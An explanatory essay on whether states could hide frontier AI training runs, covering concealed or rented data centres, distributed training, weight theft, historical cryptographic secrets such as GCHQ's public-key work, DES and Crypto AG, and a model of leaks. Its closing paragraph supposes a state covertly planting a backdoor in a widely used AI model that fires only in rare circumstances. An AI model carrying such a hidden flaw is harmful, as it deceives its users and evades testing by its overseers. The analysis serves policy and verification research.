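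Electricity use is a weaker clue because many other sites use as much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW. This is probably too low because it misses many Chinese and private company sites. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, as well as smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that run day and night. A power company would know that it had a 10 MW customer, but not that the customer was training an AI model. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, so a list of small sites would be little use.

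All of this assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the site. A state could put the computers in a mine or an ordinary-looking factory and generate its own power, so that the load never appeared in a utility's records. Perhaps a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, which may be enough for several such sites. For these reasons, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also say that they investigated concealment too little and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. A site might therefore be secret from the public but known to rival governments.

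A site with a million H100-equivalents would be far harder to hide. It would draw about a fifth as much power as New York City does on average and require the entire estimated stock of untraced chips. It would be nearly as large as the biggest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

### What the searchers have found

Epoch AI runs the most thorough public search for AI data centres. It began with 13 large American sites, which held an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46%, though the true figure could be from 30% to 79%.

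Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an existing database, and then look for building permits and satellite images. After the *New York Times* mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

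Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how closely outsiders can follow a site once they know about it. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 MW, which is more power per H100-equivalent than the table's estimates for Nvidia chips. Satellite images show workers clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Researchers later identified which buildings were running by looking for coloured streaks from spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. The site took nearly three years to reach that size after workers cleared the land, which gave satellites plenty of time to photograph it.

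But Huawei wasn't hiding the site. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, says that only three of the 86 sites listed are Chinese, because more are hard to verify from open sources. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside, so the most useful clue may be missing even when a company isn't hiding anything.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with their owners' announcements. It found inconsistencies, so the images are a useful check on official accounts. However, it covers only data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. The Federation warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and show no clear signs from above.

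The half of the world's capacity that Epoch AI hasn't mapped isn't necessarily secret, since much of it is probably in smaller or older sites that its researchers haven't got to. They haven't found a secret government site of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, which is fairly good evidence that there isn't one, at least in the United States, where their coverage is best. They haven't found one of 10,000 either, but that is almost no evidence that none exists.

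### Spreading the computers out, or sinking them

A state could also divide the work among many sites too small to attract attention. Computers training one model normally exchange huge amounts of data, which is why companies put them close together, but newer methods let distant groups work separately for longer before combining their results. Rahman concludes from a simulation that this makes large hidden runs feasible, but efficiency falls quickly as the runs get larger. The largest run Rahman simulated used 10²⁶ FLOP spread over thousands of small sites with slow connections. The resulting model would be only about as good as one trained in a single place with a fifth of the computing power.

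A few medium-sized sites with fast connections would lose much less. Either way, the state would still need the chips, and each additional site would add staff who could reveal the secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

A more unusual option is to build the data centre underwater. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Seawater would cool a larger site well, and existing undersea cables could easily carry the 150 to 200 MW that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need.

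Repairs are the main problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have a failure every half hour. Many failures need someone to replug or clean a connection. The state could install a lot of spare equipment, but laying the power cables would require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, whose movements outsiders can track. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be a much easier place to hide.

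### Hiding the work in a known data centre

A state could train the model secretly inside a known data centre rather than hide a whole building. It could rent part of the centre or order a company to provide it. The chips would already have a known owner and the cooling towers would already be on the map, so most of the searches above would find nothing unusual.

Outsiders know much less about who uses AI computing power than about who owns it. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but their agreements with customers are often secret. In September 2026, Epoch AI started publishing estimates of how much five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). At the end of 2025, the five richest developers together probably used less than half of the world total. A secret customer with 100,000 H100-equivalents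 would have needed only about 0.5% of it.

A cloud company might not know what its customers are doing. Microsoft said it hadn't known that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing phone calls in its Dutch data centres. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China is using its computing power without measures such as identity checks on cloud customers.

Some evidence would remain, including contracts, payments and the operator's staff. The cost would also be hard to overlook. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which suggests a price of up to $5 billion a year for 100,000. When computing power is scarce, other customers might wonder why a new data centre had none to rent. Even so, this seems the easiest way to hide a training run of that size, especially in China, where the law obliges companies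 to support intelligence work.

### Money, people and an easier way to get a model

Large states could afford a secret project. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates what the US government would spend today if it devoted the same share of the economy to AI as it did to its largest technical projects. The table compares these figures with recent spending on AI. The Anthropic figure comes from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the government figures are those that newspapers or officials have made public.

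| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Apollo programme at its peak, as a share of today's US economy | $244 billion a year |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, on the same basis | $122 billion a year |
| All companies' investment in AI chips and data centres, 2026 | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| OpenAI's planned spending on computing, 2026 | $50 billion |
| Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |
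| US spy agencies' programme to catch up on AI, approved in May 2026 | $9 billion |
| British fund for national security technology, extra money over four years | £330 million |

US spy agencies received $9 billion to catch up on AI, less than Anthropic spent on computing in three months. That could pay for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but not for one with a million. Classified budgets may contain more. The Manhattan Project was secret, so a government at war can hide spending on that scale from most of its citizens. But building sites could be harder to hide now, because anyone can buy satellite photographs, which nobody could do in the 1940s.

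Berg and Ho calculate that an openly funded American project could assemble 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. But it would have to combine most of the private companies' chips under one organisation, and the companies and their customers would almost certainly notice.

A secret project would also need people who know how to train the largest models, and companies compete hard for them. In 2025 Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages. If dozens of these people suddenly left for jobs they couldn't describe, their old colleagues would probably guess why. A state could avoid this by having them work on its project while they stayed at their companies, or by training less well-known researchers, though that would take longer.

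A government might avoid most of these problems by getting a finished model from a company. The NSA got access to Claude Mythos under a private arrangement, and Hegseth threatened to use emergency powers to obtain Claude on his own terms. A foreign state could try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Using a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a stolen copy could run at a site too small for satellites to recognise. Rahman also points out that adapting a trained model on scattered hardware is easier than doing the first stage of training that way.

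This would give the state a model about as good as the company's, and perhaps better at particular tasks after more training. It wouldn't explain how a state could be years ahead of every company, as the strongest version of the suspicion claims one is. States have good reason not to attempt a secret training run, because they can get most of the benefit this way with much less money and risk.

### Reports of secret national projects

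In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, titled "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast interview with the article's two reporters). According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), the magazine reported that in 2017, while arguing for billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a person can.

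When officials asked for evidence, Altman reportedly replied "I've heard things" and provided none afterwards (Somatirtha, in *Sam Altman's AI Race Claim Sparks US Funding Controversy*). The intelligence agencies looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project. One official called it a "sales pitch".

The officials were recalling a private conversation from years earlier, so the quotation may not be exact. But the agencies' failure to find a project is better evidence than a failed public search would be, because they could use intercepts and informants as well as satellites. They could still have missed a small research programme in 2017, when AI training used far less computing power. A project on the Manhattan Project's scale would have had to grow enormously since then to keep up, and would have needed a large share of China's limited chip supply. The story also shows that a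 warning about a rival's secret project can help a company raise money, so the warning alone is weak evidence that the project exists.

In the United States, calls for such a project have been public. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund" a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The commission would have had little reason to recommend starting a project it knew already existed, although it might not have known about a highly classified one. The Department of Energy has also repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project.

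Some people have also speculated that a huge military complex under construction near Beijing is for AI. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2025 that US officials believed it would be a wartime command centre. An analyst looking for evidence of AI training would want to see a large power supply and far more cooling equipment than the offices and bunkers need, not just a large site. Even that wouldn't prove it, because a command centre also has computers, and satellite images can't show what they are running.

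## Cryptographic secrets that states and companies kept for decades

A mathematical discovery is much easier to hide than the largest AI training runs, because it may need only a few people and some paper, while the training runs need chips, electricity and buildings that outsiders can detect. The best historical support for the suspicion that powerful AI could be kept secret therefore comes from cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. In the 1970s, a British intelligence agency and an American company each knew of a technique that open researchers had not found, and two spy agencies secretly owned a leading maker of code machines. All of them kept their secrets for at least 20 years.

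### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In ordinary encryption, the sender and recipient use the same secret key, so they have to share it safely beforehand. An army with thousands of units needs many keys and a secure way to deliver them. In 1969 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, thought of a way to avoid sharing keys. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, Ellis got the idea from a secret Bell Labs paper of the 1940s on adding noise to a signal and removing it again. If the recipient adds the noise, only the recipient can remove it, so the sender doesn't need a key.

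Ellis showed that such a system was possible but had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, a variant of what is now called RSA. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find them if they are large enough.

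A toy version of RSA uses the primes 3 and 11. The recipient publishes the product of the primes, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient uses the primes to calculate a private exponent, 7. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key while others listen to everything they send. The table uses the dates that O'Reilly, a technical publisher, gives for GCHQ's internal reports.

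| Discovery | GCHQ report | Open rediscovery | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A working system of the RSA type | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not know about the British work on public-key cryptography (US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*). GCHQ did not publicly disclose its discovery until December 1997, when it put online the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987 (Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*). *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (Blaze, 1997) alerted a cryptographers' mailing list to the discovery on 16 December, and Cocks described the work in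 a public talk two days later (MDWiki's *James H. Ellis*). Two of Ellis's 1970 papers stayed secret until 2016 (The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*).

GCHQ therefore hid its role for 27 years, but anyone could read about the technique for more than 20 of them, because keeping files secret doesn't stop other people from discovering the same mathematics.

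GCHQ also got less out of its lead than it could have. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British researchers did not see their method as a way to manage keys and did not think of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Businesses and private users needed both, but GCHQ worked for the military and the government. Schneier adds that nobody outside the NSA knows whether it had found the technique before the British told it.

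### IBM, the NSA and the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The cipher IBM designed became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of a secret key and looks up the results in eight tables called S-boxes.

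IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them. Many people suspected that the tables contained a hidden weakness, or "trap door", for the NSA, which had advised IBM on the design. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, gave the reasons twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). He explained that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, which it called the "T attack", and had designed the tables to resist it.

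Everyone now calls the technique differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages and studies how the differences between them change. DES mixes in the key with an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If a and b are the same part of two messages and k is the key, then:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to a table. Some input differences produce particular output differences unusually often. In the first DES table, for example, one input difference produces the same output difference in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, where an even spread would give 2. The attacker follows the likeliest differences from round to round. A pair of encrypted messages with the predicted final difference reveals something about the key.

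IBM's team capped every table at 8 in 32 and arranged the rounds so that any pattern had to pass through many tables. Each table cuts the pattern's probability to at most about a quarter of what it was. As a result, the best differential attack on DES requires the target's own machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

Coppersmith names ten developers at IBM, who worked with several consultants and the NSA. The team kept the attack secret because it worked against many other ciphers, and publishing it would have made the United States lose an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith says the decision followed discussions with the NSA, but he doesn't say who made it.

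Outsiders took much longer to catch up than they had with GCHQ. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had worked on it since 1988, soon published a general version and applied it to DES. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* presented it as a new type of attack. IBM and the NSA had been ahead for 14 to 16 years, long enough to make the suspicion of secret government knowledge quite reasonable.

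The critics of DES were wrong about the tables, but they had reason to distrust the NSA. According to SolarSPELL, an educational library, the agency helped IBM strengthen the tables while trying to persuade it to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so this left 1/256 as many. The shorter key favoured whoever had the most powerful computers for trying every key, and the NSA was an obvious candidate. But anyone could see this weakness, because the key length was public.

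According to Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had since found no stronger attack on DES, and Coppersmith did not answer. His silence is weak evidence that he had found one, because someone bound by secrecy might refuse to answer either way.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to governments. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned it. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the *Washington Post*'s February 2020 investigation, which draws on a 96-page internal CIA history from 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. More than 120 countries bought the machines, including Iran, India, Pakistan and Argentina. The Soviet Union and China never bought them, because they suspected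 that the company had links to the West.

The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had made a secret deal with US intelligence in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries the Americans approved. The NSA designed the inner workings of the company's first electronic model, introduced in 1967. The CIA and BND then bought the firm, for about $5.75 million according to the *Post* or $7 million according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. They hid their ownership by using a Liechtenstein law firm and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and don't name an owner.

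The machines did not simply transmit their keys to the NSA. Many used a shift register, a row of bits that shifts one place at each step. The bit at the end comes out, and the machine fills the empty place by combining bits from chosen positions. It mixes the stream of output bits into the message to hide it. With well-chosen positions, a simple 16-place register can run for 65,535 steps before it repeats, but a bad choice makes it repeat much sooner. If two messages use the same stretch of the stream, combining the encrypted messages cancels it out.

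The NSA designed streams that looked random but that its computers could predict. Crypto AG sold secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA could read about 57% of the encrypted messages it intercepted in 1977, and would have read 29% or less without the operation. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, said the agency could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about Iran's reactions. Inman had no qualms about the operation and called it very valuable.

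Some German officials were uncomfortable that the Americans also wanted to spy on allies such as Italy and Spain. Kornbluh (2020) asks what US officials learned about human rights abuses from the intercepts and whether they had a duty to act. The operation shows that a company can secretly serve a state for decades. It targeted governments and their diplomats, soldiers and spies, so it does not show a state using a company to control a population.

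### Who knew, and why the first leaks did not end it

Only one member of the company's new board in 1970 knew about the CIA's involvement. Later chief executives knew, and so did Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the agencies recruited in 1979 to design weaknesses that were harder to spot. The Americans told Britain's GCHQ, and the Swedish and French services knew or guessed. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring point out in *Operation Rubicon* that the owners deceived the company's employees, who numbered more than 250 by the mid-1970s.

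Some of those employees came close to the truth. Jürg Spörndli, an engineer, found that he could break one model by comparing 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. When the company hired Mengia Caflisch in 1978, NSA officials worried that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed a cipher that the NSA feared was too strong to read. It went into 50 machines before managers noticed, and they sold those machines to banks. Peter Frutiger lost his job in 1977 after he fixed the weak machines that Syria had bought, though he said in 2020 that he had known about the operation and chosen to leave.

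Swiss intelligence found out about the weaknesses in Crypto AG's encryption in 1993 and began to use them itself. Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the findings of a parliamentary committee, which concluded that only the service's successive heads and at most two other employees knew. They did not tell their ministers. The Local (2020) reports that the Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019, and that parliament still held the government partly responsible.

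The public got several strong hints long before that.

| Year | What came out | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | James Bamford's book drew on letters between Hagelin and a leading NSA codebreaker | The NSA removed letters from the library that held them |
| 1986 | President Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages about a bombing in Berlin | Iran questioned a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, but kept buying |
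| 1994 | Bühler, whom Iran had held for nine months, said on television that the BND was behind the company | Swiss police investigated but could not establish who owned it |
| 1995 | The *Baltimore Sun* reported that an NSA officer had visited Crypto AG under cover | The chief executive called the claims "pure invention" |
| 2020 | Reporters obtained the CIA and BND histories | The Swiss parliament investigated and confirmed the main facts |

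The denials worked, though they were false, at least when they came from chief executives who knew who owned the company. According to the CIA history, one executive's television appearance "may have saved the program". At least six countries cancelled or suspended contracts after the publicity of the 1990s, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. When Argentina concluded that its machines had exposed its communications in the Falklands War of 1982, Widman blamed an outdated voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying too.

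Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the story wasn't really news, since cryptographers had long known that the company weakened its machines for the Americans; the internal documents, however, were new. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) credits the German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television with revealing the whole story. The CIA and BND declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine, and the Swiss committee used other information to confirm the CIA history.

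By then the operation was over. The BND had sold its half of the company to the CIA in the early 1990s, partly because it feared exposure, and the CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018. Open research had already made the weakened machines less useful. By the late 1980s the NSA was finding it hard to design flaws that academics would miss, and strong encryption later became standard in ordinary software.

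### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. David Grimes, a physicist, assumed that one leak from any insider is enough to expose it. If N people know and each has a probability p of exposing the secret in a given year, then:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Here φ is the expected number of exposures a year and L is the probability that the secret is out after t years.

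Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: PRISM, an FBI scandal over unreliable forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest estimate, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about one chance in 244,000 per person per year. The FBI case gave the highest, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 4,100. The table applies both estimates to secrets with 1,000 and 30,000 insiders.

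| Insiders | Yearly chance per person | Out within 10 years | Out within 50 years | Time to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% | 18% | 170 years |
| 30,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 68% | 99.7% | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 89% | Over 99.9% | 3 years |
| 30,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 8 months |

The six years in the second row are an input to Grimes's calculation, not a prediction. PRISM lasted about six years, and he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders. If only 1,000 people really knew about PRISM, the same method would give each insider a yearly chance of leaking 30 times as high. Grimes used the larger number to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

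The paper also contained a mathematical error. It used the same formula for groups that shrink as members die, and some of its curves showed the probability of exposure falling over time. That is impossible, because a secret that is out can't become secret again. A reader pointed this out within days (nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). In March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the sum of the changing yearly rates:

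L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

The results for a constant number of insiders did not change, so the table above still follows from the model. For a single event whose participants gradually die, the number of participants that gives a 5% risk of exposure rose from about 650 to 1,328, and the risk is now measured over ten years.

Other problems are harder to fix. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that three cases can't give a general value of p when one estimate is more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* accepted that larger and older conspiracies are more likely to be exposed, but did not accept that Grimes had found the formula for this.

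All three cases are also secrets that came out. Undiscovered secrets can't be included in the data, so the estimates may make leaks look more likely than they are. Grimes acknowledged this but thought his generous estimates of how many people were involved more than made up for it. The model also treats insiders as independent and equally likely to talk, but insiders influence one another, and a systems administrator with access to thousands of files can do far more damage than a clerk who has heard a rumour.

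Crypto AG is a good test of the model because it was not among the three cases used to estimate p. Nobody has published a count of the people who knew who owned the company. If 251 insiders kept the secret for 50 years, the model gives a 5% chance of exposure with the lowest estimate of p and a 95% chance with the highest, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

The case is a more serious problem for the assumption that one leak is enough. Former employees made largely correct accusations in 1994, and the operation continued for another 24 years. Customers had to weigh those accusations against firm denials, and replacing their machines would have been expensive. Snowden's leak had a much greater effect because he brought documents. A model of secrecy would need to include at least the probability that somebody talks and the probability that the people who matter believe it.

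### How far a frontier model resembles these secrets

| | GCHQ's discovery | Differential cryptanalysis | Crypto AG | Secretly training a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three researchers and their readers | Ten named IBM developers, consultants and the NSA | A few executives and several spy agencies | Researchers, engineers, builders and suppliers |
| Equipment | Paper | Paper and ordinary computers | A factory that everyone knew about | Up to a million advanced chips and their power supply |
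| Money | Salaries | Part of a commercial project | About $6–7 million to buy | Billions of dollars |
| Commercial value | Large, but GCHQ didn't use it | IBM could sell DES without revealing the attack | Profitable for years because customers didn't know | Large, but mostly lost if nobody can use the model |

The comparison with cryptographic secrets works best for a training method. Like Ellis's idea, a better way to train models might fit in a short report that few people have read. It could also reduce the number of chips a secret project needed, so satellites or sales records would be less likely to reveal the project. But testing a new training method requires large experiments, whereas Cocks could check his method with arithmetic.

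Outsiders would probably also find the method sooner. In the early 1970s few people outside governments worked on ciphers, yet they took only two to six years to match GCHQ. Today several rich companies and many universities are looking for better ways to train AI, and they can use AI to help. A method that was unusually hard to find could still stay secret for as long as differential cryptanalysis did, but its holder could not count on that.

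Companies, at least, also have less incentive to hide a frontier model than codebreakers have to hide their methods. A codebreaking method loses much of its value when it becomes public, because the targets change their ciphers, while a company earns money from a frontier model only if people can use it.

Crypto AG suggests that a state could instead secretly influence an AI product that everyone already uses. This would not require a hidden data centre or a model ahead of its rivals, and perhaps only a few executives and engineers would have to know. No documents like the CIA history have surfaced about a leading AI company. Testing would be a less reliable safeguard than it was at Crypto AG, where Spörndli and Caflisch could analyse a cipher's design mathematically. Nobody can yet analyse the billions of numbers in a large model that way, so a deliberate flaw that appeared only in rare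 circumstances could be very hard to find.
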